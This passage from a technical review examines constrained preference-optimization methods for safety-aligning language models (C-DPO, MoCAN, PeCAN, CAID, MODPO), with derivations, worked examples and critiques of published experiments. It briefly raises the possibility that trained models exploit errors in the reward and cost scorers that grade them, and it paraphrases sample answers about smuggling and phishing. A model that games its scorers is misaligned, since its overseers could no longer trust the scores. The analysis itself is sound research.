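5. Store the model along with its average reward and cost.

After the last round, the algorithm returns the stored model with the highest average reward among those whose average cost is within the limit.

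When λ rises, more of the disputed pairs flip to the safer answer in the next round, and some flip back when it falls. With the paper's α of 0.04, an average cost 5 above the limit raises λ by 0.2. The update doesn't prevent λ from falling below zero, which later work corrects.

C-DPO does generate new answers, but only to measure the model. None of them enter the training data.

Cycling is less of a concern than in Safe RLHF because the model can adapt to each value of λ before it changes. A large α can still make λ overshoot, but the final selection limits the damage because it can return a model from any round. However, each value of λ tried requires a complete DPO run.

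### Sampled labels in the proof

Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, DPO on the relabelled pairs gives the same model as maximising the penalised objective directly. They adapt a result from *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024).

Like DPO, the proof pairs each scoring function with its best policy. The Bradley–Terry loss of the scoring function then equals the DPO loss of that policy.

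Suppose that r − λc has the lowest possible Bradley–Terry loss on the relabelled data. If another policy had a lower DPO loss than the best policy for r − λc, the scoring function paired with that policy would have a lower Bradley–Terry loss than r − λc. This contradicts the assumption, so the best policy for r − λc also minimises the DPO loss.

The proof therefore depends on r − λc minimising the loss. Liu and colleagues say this requires labels that follow the probabilities P_λ, and enough of them to reproduce those probabilities accurately. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) states a similar requirement for its own relabelling method, and adds that the network must be able to represent every policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) likewise says that the exact match between reward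 and policy depends on the policy being "tabular", meaning that the probability of each answer to each prompt can be adjusted separately. A neural network does not allow this, because it shares its weights across all prompts and answers.

The example pair shows why plentiful sampled labels work. Write h for β times the gap between the log-ratios of B and A, which is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss. If B wins a share p of many draws, the average loss on this pair is

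$$-p\log\sigma(h)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-h)$$

Its slope with respect to h is σ(h) − p, so the minimum lies where σ(h) = p. Since p = σ(10λ − 3), training moves h to 10λ − 3, which is B's lead in combined score, as the theory requires. The draws that go to A stop h from growing further.

### Hard labels in the code

In their code, Liu and colleagues give each pair a single hard label to save computation, though they acknowledge that they should ideally sample many labels.

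At λ = 0.4, the share p in the formula above then becomes 1 instead of 0.73, and the loss is −log σ(h). This loss has no minimum because it keeps falling as h grows, from 0.127 at h = 2 to 0.007 at h = 5 and 0.00005 at h = 10. The loss over the whole dataset has no minimum either. Hard labels always follow the order of r − λc, so each doubling of all the combined scores lowers the loss further. The function r − λc is therefore no longer the minimiser, and the proof does not cover the procedure that produced the results. The original theorem by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues assumes that a minimiser exists, specifically to exclude cases where the loss pushes some rewards to infinity.

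Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had already described what DPO does with such labels. If one answer always beats another, the Bradley–Terry model can fit this only with an infinite gap in reward. The best policy then gives the losing answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. In their simplest example, the reference model chooses between two answers with equal probability and people always prefer the first. The optimal policy under DPO always gives the first answer, even when β is very large and should keep the probability of each answer close to 50%.

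They also tested this numerically, with three possible answers and one recorded comparison for each pair. One answer won both of its comparisons, and after 18,000 training steps DPO had put nearly all the probability on it at every β they tried. Ten random seeds gave almost identical results. These toy policies have one adjustable number per answer, so they show which policy training with this loss approaches, but not how fast a language model would approach it.

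Relabelling pairs does the most damage when the two responses' combined scores are nearly tied. At λ = 0.31, B leads A by only 0.1, and a sampled label would favour it 52.5% of the time. With β = 0.1, the theoretical optimum multiplies B's odds relative to A by only about 2.7. Training on the hard label has no such limit, and favours B as strongly as it would if B led by 7. At λ = 0.29, it favours A just as strongly. The difference hardly matters when the lead is large, because the theoretical optimum then also rules out A for practical purposes. At λ = 1, it multiplies B's odds by e⁷⁰.

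Scorer errors also matter most for near-ties, since a small error can reverse the order. Unlike a hard label, a label sampled at 52.5% reflects that uncertainty. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) similarly argues that DPO can treat a human preference as certain even when people are split almost evenly between two answers.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF suffers less from this problem because a trained reward model doesn't fit the labels perfectly. Its scores therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty can still keep the policy near the reference model. C-DPO also starts with finite scores from trained reward and cost models, but it loses this protection when it converts them to hard labels.

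Drawing one random label per pair would not fully restore it. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains that when a dataset records only one label per pair, the preference appears to have probability 1, and DPO then overfits regardless of the KL coefficient. A single draw would make the model certain about A in 27% of cases like the example. The benefit appears only across many similar pairs, where a network with shared weights must compromise between conflicting labels. Huang and colleagues rely on this in their model-based method, MoCAN, which draws its labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities.

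A remedy that takes less computation is to use the probability as a weight. Each pair would enter the loss twice, with B as the winner at weight p and A as the winner at weight 1 − p, as in the formula above. This needs no random draws or extra answers. The stored scores give p, and DPO already computes both log-ratios, so the method would keep the saving that Liu and colleagues sought from hard labels.

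Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO), a different loss that trains the gap between the two log-ratios toward a fixed target of 1/(2β). This keeps the gap finite and makes β effective again. With hard labels, however, the target is the same whether one answer leads by 0.1 or by 7, so IPO would not recover the size of the lead.

### Fifteen rounds on Llama-2-7B

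Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, on BeaverTails to produce the reference model. They wanted it to be familiar with safety-related topics but still give both harmful and harmless answers, so that it had room to improve. For C-DPO, they randomly sampled 15,000 pairs from the BeaverTails training set and scored them with the first-round Beaver reward and cost models.

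| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Rounds | 15 |
| Cost limit τ | 0 |
| Starting λ | 0.5 |
| Step size α for λ | 0.04 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.1 |
| DPO steps per round | up to 3,000 |
| Pairs per step | 16 |
| Answers per cost estimate | 4 for each of 1,000 prompts |

A full-length round of DPO processes 48,000 pairs, about three passes through the data. Stopping there keeps the gaps between log-ratios finite, even though the hard-label loss has no minimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a standard way to limit this kind of overfitting. With early stopping, the number of steps and the learning rate help determine how far the model drifts, whereas in theory only β does.

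All the training ran on one 40 GB A100 graphics card, compared with eight 80 GB cards for Safe RLHF. Part of this reduction in hardware comes from dropping PPO and its critics, and part from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. The full run could still involve up to 45,000 DPO steps, plus 60,000 generated answers for the cost estimates.

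The multiplier λ settled near 0.4 after several rounds, and the best models came from rounds 8 and 9. Sampling error in the cost estimates probably had little effect on λ. If costs varied as much as they did on the test prompts, the average from 4,000 answers would typically be off by 0.3 to 0.5, which would move λ by only 0.01 to 0.02.

### Reward and cost on the test prompts

For the final evaluation, Liu and colleagues sampled 2,000 prompts from the BeaverTails test set and had each model answer every prompt five times. The reward and cost models that had labelled the training pairs also graded these answers. The table gives the mean of each score, followed by its spread across answers:

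| Model | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.78 ± 7.07 | 10.63 ± 19.72 |
| DPO for helpfulness | 6.16 ± 6.15 | 12.45 ± 18.63 |
| Beaver-v1 (Safe RLHF) | 0.39 ± 6.01 | −11.64 ± 10.14 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 ± 5.79 | −9.47 ± 12.41 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 ± 5.59 | −0.58 ± 16.70 |

The paper's text calls the figures after the ± signs variances, but they make sense only as standard deviations. If 19.72 were a variance, the standard deviation would be 4.4, and the reference model, with a mean cost of 10.63, would almost never give a safe answer. But Liu and colleagues chose that model partly because it gives both safe and unsafe answers.

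The rows for DPO and the two C-DPO models are the most informative. For the DPO baseline, Liu and colleagues relabelled the pairs with the reward model alone, which is equivalent to C-DPO at λ = 0. All three models therefore share a starting point, a labelling method and a set of graders, and differ in λ. Raising λ from 0 to 0.4 lowered the average cost by 13.03 and the average reward by 1.90. Raising it from 0.4 to 1 lowered cost by another 8.89 and reward by another 1.36. Relabelling gives control over the trade-off, at least as these scorers measure it.

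The model at λ = 0.4 also beat the reference model on both measures, with a reward 2.48 higher and an average cost 11.21 lower. DPO for helpfulness gained more reward, but its average cost was higher than the reference model's.

It is less clear whether training at λ = 0.4 gives the best model for that multiplier. In theory, this model should maximise the average of r − 0.4c, minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model. Its average for r − 0.4c is 4.26 + 0.23 = 4.49, while the model trained at λ = 1 averages 2.90 + 3.79 = 6.69, which is 2.2 higher. At β = 0.1, the theory can hold only if the λ = 1 model's KL divergence is at least 22 higher, and the published results don't include KL figures. Hard labels are another possible explanation, since training on them no longer targets r − 0.4c minus a KL penalty.

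### The spread behind an average of −0.58

An average cost of −0.58 is slightly below the limit of zero. Five answers to one prompt tend to resemble each other, so 10,000 answers carry less information than 10,000 independent ones. Treating the five as fully redundant gives a 95% range of about −1.3 to 0.2 for the true average. The model probably meets the limit, but a small breach is still possible.

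The standard deviation of 16.70 matters more in practice. It is nearly 30 times the distance between the mean and zero, so many individual answers must have costs well above zero, offset by very safe answers elsewhere. If costs followed a bell curve, about 49% of this model's answers would have a positive cost, compared with 22% for C-DPO at λ = 1 and 13% for Beaver-v1. These shares are rough because real costs tend to cluster on either side of zero. Liu and colleagues report that the model gives more harmful answers at λ = 0.4 than at λ = 1, and note that their objective controls the average cost but does little to control the spread.

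In one of the paper's sample answers, the λ = 0.4 model described how to smuggle goods across a border by scouting a route and hiding the goods from customs. Given the same question, the λ = 1 model explained licences and customs clearance. When asked how to cheat in an exam, the λ = 0.4 model said that cheating was wrong and then gave tips, while the λ = 1 model recommended studying.

A low average cost doesn't guarantee a safe response to a particular prompt either. Beaver-v1 had the lowest average cost in the table, yet it also gave steps for smuggling. When asked to argue that men make better leaders, it did so, whereas both C-DPO models disputed the premise.

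Liu and colleagues say that C-DPO provides a safety guarantee that DPO lacks, but Du and colleagues list it among the methods with no theoretical guarantee for the model they return. C-DPO estimates each candidate model's average cost and rejects those over the limit. The estimate comes from training prompts and has no margin for sampling error. Choosing the candidate with the highest reward also tends to favour models close to the limit, where an error in the estimate is most likely to let through a model that exceeds the limit.

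### The comparison with Safe RLHF

Liu and colleagues conclude that C-DPO earns significantly higher rewards than Safe RLHF under the same safety constraint. At λ = 1, its average reward is 2.51 higher than Beaver-v1's, and its average cost is 2.17 higher. With 2,000 prompts, the gap in reward is far too large to be noise from the choice of answers, but it may be mostly due to something other than C-DPO.

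Safe RLHF and C-DPO started from different models. Liu and colleagues used Beaver-v1 as published, which Dai and colleagues had built with Safe RLHF from Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's first LLaMA-7B. The C-DPO models came from the newer Llama-2-7B, with further training on BeaverTails. Du and colleagues describe the same Alpaca model as a version of Llama 2, but Dai and colleagues, who trained it, say it came from the first LLaMA. The table has no row for Alpaca-7B before safety training, so readers can't tell how much of Beaver-v1's lower reward came from its starting point. Running C-DPO on Alpaca-7B, or Safe RLHF on the fine-tuned Llama 2, would have separated the effect of the method from that of the starting model.

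The models also trade reward against cost differently, and neither C-DPO model beats Beaver-v1 on both scores. Beaver-v1's average cost is more than 11 below the limit, so it gave up reward for safety that the constraint did not require. This is a fair criticism of Beaver-v1 as a solution to the stated problem, but it does not mean that PPO would get less reward than C-DPO at the same average cost.

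Another problem is that the same scorers labelled the preference pairs and graded the models, so either model could have learned to exploit the scorers' mistakes. The experiment included no human ratings or independent judge to detect this. Using the same scorers for both tasks doesn't obviously favour either method, because Safe RLHF also trains against reward and cost models from the Beaver project. The only outside check is the sample answers from the two C-DPO models and Beaver-v1, which are too few to rank the models.

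Liu and colleagues fixed the random seed at 42 for all training and testing, so the spreads in the table describe variation between answers from one trained model, not between repeated training runs. The gap of 13 in average cost between λ = 0 and λ = 0.4 is probably too large to be an accident of one seed. It is unknown whether a second run would also settle at 0.4 or again end up just inside the limit. Later comparisons don't settle this, since Du and colleagues did not include C-DPO among the six methods they tested against their own.

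Nearly all of the 15 models in the experiment were used only to estimate the cost for the next update to λ. Huang and colleagues object that this takes far more memory and computation than necessary, because one can estimate the slope of the dual function at any λ from the reference model's answers, which need to be scored only once.

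## Computing the multiplier before training, 2024 and 2025

In May 2024, Huang and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania showed how to compute the right multiplier before any training, using scored answers from the reference model. A single DPO run at that λ then replaces the fifteen runs in C-DPO. This works because the dual function D(λ) has an exact formula that depends only on the reference model and the scores.

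### A limit relative to the reference model

Huang and colleagues state the limit as a margin b. The trained model's average cost must be at least b lower than the reference model's, which is the earlier constraint with

$$\tau=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[c(x,y)]-b$$

The margin helps when a cost model has learned only from comparisons, because its scores then have no fixed zero. A prompt-dependent shift in those scores moves both models' averages equally and cancels out of the margin, but it would distort a fixed limit such as τ = 0. Meeting the margin doesn't guarantee that a model is safe, since a model that improves by 5 points on a very harmful one may still be harmful.

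### Deriving the dual function

At a given λ, the best policy is the reference model reweighted by the combined score:

$$\pi_\lambda(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}{Z_\lambda(x)}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z_\lambda(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\right]$$

Dividing by π_ref, taking logarithms, multiplying by β and averaging over this policy's own answers gives its drift penalty:

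$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\lambda\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r-\lambda c]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z_\lambda(x)]$$

The Lagrangian is the average combined score, minus this penalty, plus λτ. The average combined score therefore cancels, which leaves

$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\right]+\lambda\tau$$

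Differentiating the logarithm brings down a factor of −c/β and divides by Z_λ(x). The result is an average of −c under the reweighted policy, so the slope is

$$D'(\lambda)=\tau-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c]$$

Differentiating again gives the curvature:

$$D''(\lambda)=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\lambda}(c(x,y))\big]$$

Raising λ moves probability from harmful answers to less harmful ones, and it can move more probability when the answers to a prompt differ a lot in cost. Only differences between answers to the same prompt matter, because the model does not choose its prompts.

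A variance is never negative, so D never curves downward and any local minimum is global. Huang and colleagues show that this minimum is unique when some policy lies strictly within the limit and costs vary among the answers to at least some prompts. With several limits, each with its own multiplier, uniqueness requires that no weighted combination of the costs depend only on the prompt. Otherwise, different sets of multipliers could give the same policy.

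### The example pair, solved

Answer A in the earlier example has a reward of 4 and a cost of 6, and answer B has a reward of 1 and a cost of −4. Suppose that the reference model gives each of them half the time, β is 1 and τ is 0. The dual function is then

$$D(\lambda)=\log\!\Big(\tfrac12 e^{4-6\lambda}+\tfrac12 e^{1+4\lambda}\Big)$$

| λ | Chance of A | Average cost | Slope of D | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
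| 0 | 95% | 5.53 | −5.53 | 3.36 |
| 0.2 | 73% | 3.31 | −3.31 | 2.42 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.20 |
| 0.34 | 40% | 0.01 | −0.01 | 2.18 |
| 0.4 | 27% | −1.31 | 1.31 | 2.22 |
| 1 | 0.1% | −3.99 | 3.99 | 4.31 |

If p is the chance of A, the average cost is 6p − 4(1 − p) = 10p − 4, which is zero at p = 0.4. The chance of A under the reweighted policy is σ(3 − 10λ). Setting this to 0.4 gives λ = 0.3 + log(1.5)/10, or about 0.34. The policy that gives A 40% of the time has an average reward of 2.2 and a KL divergence of 0.02, so its penalised reward is 2.18. That matches the minimum of D, as strong duality requires.

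At λ = 0.34 the curvature is 100 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 24, so an error of 0.01 in λ changes the average cost by about 0.24. Reducing β to 0.1 moves the solution to λ = 0.304 and multiplies the curvature by ten. The same error then changes the average cost by more than 2, so a weak drift penalty makes it harder to meet a cost limit precisely.

### Finding λ from reference answers

The slope depends on the average cost of answers from π_λ, a model that nobody has trained. However, π_λ differs from the reference model only by known weights, so a weighted average over reference answers gives the same number:

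$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c]=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w_\lambda\,c]}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w_\lambda]}\right],\qquad w_\lambda=\exp\!\Big(\frac{r-\lambda c}{\beta}\Big)$$

The search for λ takes four steps:

1. Have the reference model write many answers to each prompt, and store the reward and cost of every answer.
2. At the current λ, compute each answer's weight and divide it by the total for its prompt.
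3. Average the costs with these weights, first within each prompt and then across prompts.
4. Raise λ if the average is above τ and lower it if the average is below, replacing any negative value with zero. Return to step 2 until λ stops moving.

Only the first step needs a language model. Huang and colleagues generated 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, or 128,000 in total, about twice as many as the full C-DPO run. The saving comes from training once instead of fifteen times. A developer can reuse the same scores for any other limit or value of β, and so can see how λ changes with the limit before choosing either.

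The last part of step 4 corrects a flaw in C-DPO, whose update lets λ fall below zero. Suppose the example has a loose limit of τ = 5.8. With no penalty, the average cost is 5.53, which already meets the limit, so the right multiplier is zero. Without the correction, λ falls to about −0.09, where the average cost reaches 5.8. A negative λ raises an answer's score for being harmful, so the method would train the model to give more harmful answers until the average cost reached the limit. Liu and colleagues probably didn't run into this, because their λ settled near 0.4.

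### Too few answers per prompt

The weighted average is slightly biased because it divides one estimate by another. Huang and colleagues accept this and report that the estimate stabilises quickly once each prompt has enough answers. When they recomputed λ with different amounts of data, about 600 prompts were enough for reasonably large margins. With fewer than roughly 100 answers per prompt, λ came out too high, especially for large margins.

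The example pair shows the cause. Suppose many prompts have these two possible answers, and two reference answers are drawn for each prompt. A quarter of the prompts get A twice and a quarter get B twice, and no weighting can change the average cost for those prompts. The search has to meet the limit by reweighting the other half, so it returns λ = 0.385 instead of 0.341. At that multiplier, the ideal model gives A 30% of the time and has an average cost of −1, which is safer than the limit requires. With four answers per prompt, the estimate falls to 0.354.

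A stricter limit makes the problem worse. If τ is −2, the true multiplier is 0.44, but with two sampled answers per prompt the estimated average cost can't fall below −1.5, so the search never finds a multiplier that meets the limit. The estimated average cost can't fall below the average of the lowest cost sampled for each prompt. Overestimating the multiplier reduces helpfulness but not safety, at least if training then reaches the ideal model.

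### MoCAN

Huang and colleagues built two algorithms on this search. MoCAN (model-based constrained alignment via dualization) uses ready-made reward and cost models. After finding λ, it scores both answers in each training pair with r − λc, samples a label for the pair from those scores, and runs DPO once on the relabelled pairs. The pairs can come from the reference model or an existing dataset.

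The team aligned the Peking group's reproduction of Alpaca-7B, using the first-round Beaver reward and cost models as scorers. Their dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, has about 27,000 training pairs and 3,000 test pairs. They set β to 0.1 and trained with LoRA for three passes through the data.

Aligning each model took about 15 hours on one 48 GB A6000 graphics card. Huang and colleagues estimate that this cuts running time by at least 25% compared with earlier methods, but the comparison is rough. The 20-hour baseline comes from training the much smaller GPT-2 with constrained PPO, and no running time was available for C-DPO. For Safe RLHF, Huang and colleagues guessed 40 to 60 hours, believing that no figure had been published. Dai and colleagues had reported 10 to 20 hours per round on eight cards, or 80 to 160 card-hours per round, so the saving over Safe RLHF is probably larger than Huang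 and colleagues estimated.

### PeCAN

PeCAN, the preference-based version, needs no reward or cost model. It first runs DPO twice on human labels, once for helpfulness and once for safety, to produce two models, π_r and π_s. By the DPO identity, a model's log-probability ratio against the reference model equals the score it was trained on, divided by β and shifted by an amount that depends only on the prompt. PeCAN therefore replaces the combined score with

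$$s_\lambda(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\lambda\,\beta\log\frac{\pi_s(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The second term has a plus sign because π_s favours safe answers, so its log-ratio replaces −c. In the example with β = 1, an ideal π_r prefers A to B by odds of e³ to 1, and an ideal π_s prefers B to A by odds of e¹⁰ to 1. The log-ratios recover the gap of 3 in reward and the gap of 10 in cost.

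As in DPO, the shifts cancel between two answers to one prompt. They also cancel in the margin, which becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_s(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_s)\;\ge\;\frac{b}{\beta}$$

PeCAN can estimate every term from reference answers, so it finds λ with the same search as MoCAN. It then relabels the dataset's own pairs with s_λ and runs DPO a third time. A fixed limit would not work because the log-ratios have no meaningful zero. PeCAN can also reuse models that others have already aligned, if the β used for each is known.

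PeCAN still has to train two auxiliary models as large as the final one. Du and colleagues criticize safety-alignment methods that train three models for using too much memory.

### Predicted and measured safety

The dual search predicts how much safer the trained model will be, and Huang and colleagues tested this by training MoCAN at eight multipliers. For each model, they scored two answers to every test prompt with the Beaver cost model. The table compares the predicted fall in average cost with a 95% confidence interval for the measured fall:

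| λ | Predicted fall in cost | Measured fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall within the interval, including the last, which equals its upper end. At λ = 0.50 and 0.90, the models were slightly safer than predicted. At the three highest multipliers, the middle of the interval is 0.1 to 0.2 below the prediction, so those models may have fallen slightly short of their margins. The intervals cover variation between test answers but not between training runs.

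At λ = 0.10 the trained model was more harmful than the reference model, as predicted. Training for helpfulness raised the average cost unless the multiplier was at least about 0.35. Further increases had less and less effect. Going from 0.35 to 0.75 lowered the predicted cost by 2.73, while going from 1.25 to 2.00 lowered it by only 0.85. The curvature formula explains this, since cost varies little among the answers of a model that already gives mostly safe ones.

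The match between theory and training is impressive, given that C-DPO's published scores were hard to reconcile with the theory. But the predictions may be accurate partly by luck. With β at 0.1, an answer whose combined score is one point higher than another's gets e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as much weight. Among 128 answers, one or two will therefore often have nearly all the weight for a prompt. The table supports this. Between λ = 0.35 and 0.75, the predicted cost falls by 6.8 per unit of λ. By the curvature formula, this implies a standard deviation of only about 0.8 in the weighted costs of a typical prompt's answers.

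The prediction is thus close to the average cost of the best-scoring answer out of 128. The true optimum at β = 0.1 could favour even higher-scoring answers that are too rare to appear in the sample. Three passes of DPO probably also stop short of that optimum. If so, the predictions match the trained models because both are closer to the reference model than the optimum is, and they might no longer match after longer training or with a different β.

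### MoCAN and PeCAN under an outside judge

Because the Beaver models had both labelled the training pairs and graded the results, Huang and colleagues also used GPT-4-turbo as a judge. It compared each trained model's answers with the reference model's, using safety prompts from the Safe RLHF project and helpfulness prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions. Models trained with higher multipliers were again safer and less helpful. At any given level of helpfulness, MoCAN was the safest of the methods compared, which included Beaver-v1 and DPO trained on helpfulness or safety alone.

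This is better evidence against Safe RLHF than Liu and colleagues had, because MoCAN and Beaver-v1 start from the same kind of model and the judge played no part in training either of them. But the comparison left out C-DPO, so it doesn't show whether computing λ in advance gives a better model or only reduces the computation needed to train one. The safety judgements are also partly about helpfulness, because the judge was first told to evaluate "the helpfulness and quality" of the responses, and was also told to expect more helpful information from an answer that is already safe.

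PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN. Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the two preliminary DPO runs, whose log-ratios are poor measures of what people prefer. They tested how well calibrated each kind of score was. With a well-calibrated score, when the gap between two answers implies an 80% chance that people will prefer one of them, people prefer it about 80% of the time. On the test pairs, the Beaver models' scores were better calibrated overall than the log-ratios.

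PeCAN is especially prone to this problem because it needs accurate values for very small probabilities. In the example, an ideal π_s gives A a probability of 0.005%. If training left that at 0.1%, the apparent gap in cost would be 6.9 instead of 10. At λ = 0.4, PeCAN would then label B as preferred 44% of the time rather than the correct 73%. Errors in the other direction are just as likely, since DPO on a single human label per pair tends to exaggerate the gap.

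Another weakness is that some of the published sample answers are garbled. When someone wanted to punch a colleague, a PeCAN model trained at β = 0.025 replied with a sentence that, read literally, advises against settling the matter without violence. The same model said not to create a phishing email without the consent of the people affected. A safety-only DPO model trained at β = 0.01 also produced garbled text. These are isolated examples, but they fit the collapse in quality that Cherednichenko and Klypa found with DPO at β = 0.01. MoCAN's samples, from β = 0.1, read fluently but are not always safe. Its reply about phishing goes on to describe the links and scare tactics that such emails use.

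### When the scorers are wrong

All of this treats the reward and cost models as correct. Huang and colleagues also prove a bound on the damage that inaccurate scorers can do. Let ε_r be the root-mean-square error in the reward gap between two reference answers to the same prompt, and ε_c the same for cost. Let M(π) be the root-mean-square value of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over reference answers, which equals 1 for the reference model and grows as a policy moves away from it. Write π̂ for the policy that is optimal under the learned scorers and π* for the true optimum. Then the true average cost of π̂ exceeds the limit by at most

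$$\frac{1+M(\hat\pi)}{\sqrt2}\,\varepsilon_c$$

and its penalised reward falls short of the best possible by at most

$$\frac{M(\hat\pi)+M(\pi^*)}{\sqrt2}\,\varepsilon_r$$

The bounds are tight only near the reference model. For the 40–60 policy in the example, M is 1.02 and the first bound is 1.4 times ε_c. For a policy that puts all its weight on answers the reference model gives once in 128 tries, M is 11.3 and the bound is 8.7 times ε_c, so an error of half a point in the cost gap could use up most of a margin of 5. The bounds loosen because scorer accuracy in the theorem is measured on typical reference answers, while a policy that has drifted far relies on scores for rare ones.

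The theorem also assumes that π* meets the limit according to the learned scorers. This is a strict requirement because π* sits exactly on the limit whenever the limit changes the optimum, so a cost model that overstates the average cost of π* by any amount breaks the assumption. If the learned cost of answer A in the example were 6.5 instead of 6, π* would have a learned average cost of 0.2 and exceed the limit.

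The proof of the bound on cost does not use this assumption, so only the bound on reward needs it. A small violation may do little harm. If A's cost is overstated as 6.5, the best policy gives A 38% of the time instead of 40%, and its average reward drops from 2.20 to 2.14. The experiments do not test the theorem because they treat the Beaver scores as true.

### Repeating the search with a real network

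A real network cannot represent every policy, so the λ that suits the ideal policy may be wrong for the network, and a method that trains only once cannot correct it. Zhang and colleagues return to repeated training for this reason in *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025).

CAID uses the same basic loop as C-DPO, in which λ is adjusted based on the trained model's average cost and the model is then retrained. Zhang and colleagues, who developed CAID, also analyze what the loop can achieve with a network of limited flexibility.

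To see what the repetition can fix, suppose that the network in the example always gives A five percentage points more often than the ideal policy. At the computed λ of 0.341, it gives A 45% of the time and its average cost is 0.5, which exceeds the limit. The search on reference answers can't detect this. CAID would measure the excess and raise λ to about 0.362, where the ideal policy gives A 35% of the time and the network gives it 40% of the time.

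Zhang and colleagues call the network's shortfall the parametrization gap, ν. They use ν to bound the difference between the best value over all distributions and the dual value that the network can reach. They also use it to bound how far the trained model can fall short on reward and on the limit when λ is close to its best value for that network. Such bounds are possible because moving a share δ of probability between answers changes the average cost by at most δ times the range of costs. In the example, costs span 10 points, so a shift of 0.05 changes the average by at most 0.5.

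The strength of the guarantee depends on the network, and ν is hard to measure for a model with billions of parameters. The guarantee also does not establish that alternating updates converge when each update is only partial. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* describes how to design iterative updates with a guarantee for the final model as a question that earlier work, including CAID, left open.

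Zhang and colleagues compared the repeated method with the one-shot version on PKU-SafeRLHF at margins from 3 to 9, whereas Huang and colleagues had tested margins only up to 5.4. They report that repetition brought models closer to the required margins and improved the trade-off between helpfulness and safety, but added about 150 minutes of computing. Their results table lists identical figures for the repeated method at margins of 3 and 4, which may be a copying error, so the comparison at those margins deserves less weight. They also tested two limits at once, which Huang and colleagues had left to future work for lack of suitable data.

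Repetition should matter most for strict limits. At margins up to 5.4, Huang and colleagues' one-shot models came within about half a point of the predictions, leaving little for repetition to correct. Larger margins push the model further from the reference model, where predictions from 128 sampled answers are less reliable and the network's limitations have more effect.

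## Doing without separate reward and cost models, 2023 to 2026

PeCAN replaced the reward and cost models with two DPO-trained models, but still used the new models' scores to relabel every pair. MODPO, SACPO and primal-dual DPO keep the annotators' labels and change the training loss instead. All three start from the formula for the best policy at a given λ. MODPO solves it for the reward, primal-dual DPO for the cost, and SACPO splits it into two factors.

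### MODPO: cost as a margin

Multi-objective DPO (MODPO) dates from October 2023, the same month as Safe RLHF. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* presents it as a way to train a range of models for users with different priorities, so there is no cost limit to meet and the developer picks λ.

Taking logarithms of the best policy for r − λc and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\lambda c(x,y)+\beta\log Z_\lambda(x)$$

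Helpfulness labels depend on the difference in r between two answers to one prompt, so the Z term cancels, as in DPO. With y_w now the more helpful answer and y_l the less helpful one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MODPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}+\lambda\big[c(x,y_w)-c(x,y_l)\big]\right)\right]$$

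This is the DPO loss with one added term, called the margin. In code it takes two extra lines.

The earlier example pair shows the margin's effect. Answer A has a reward of 4 and a cost of 6, and answer B has a reward of 1 and a cost of −4. Annotators asked about helpfulness should prefer A 95% of the time, since σ(3) = 0.95. At λ = 0.4, the margin for A over B is 0.4 × 10 = 4. If h is β times A's lead over B in log-ratio, the average loss is lowest where σ(h + 4) = 0.95, which gives h = −1. The trained model therefore favours B by 1 point, exactly as it would with sampled relabelling, even though most of the labels favour A.

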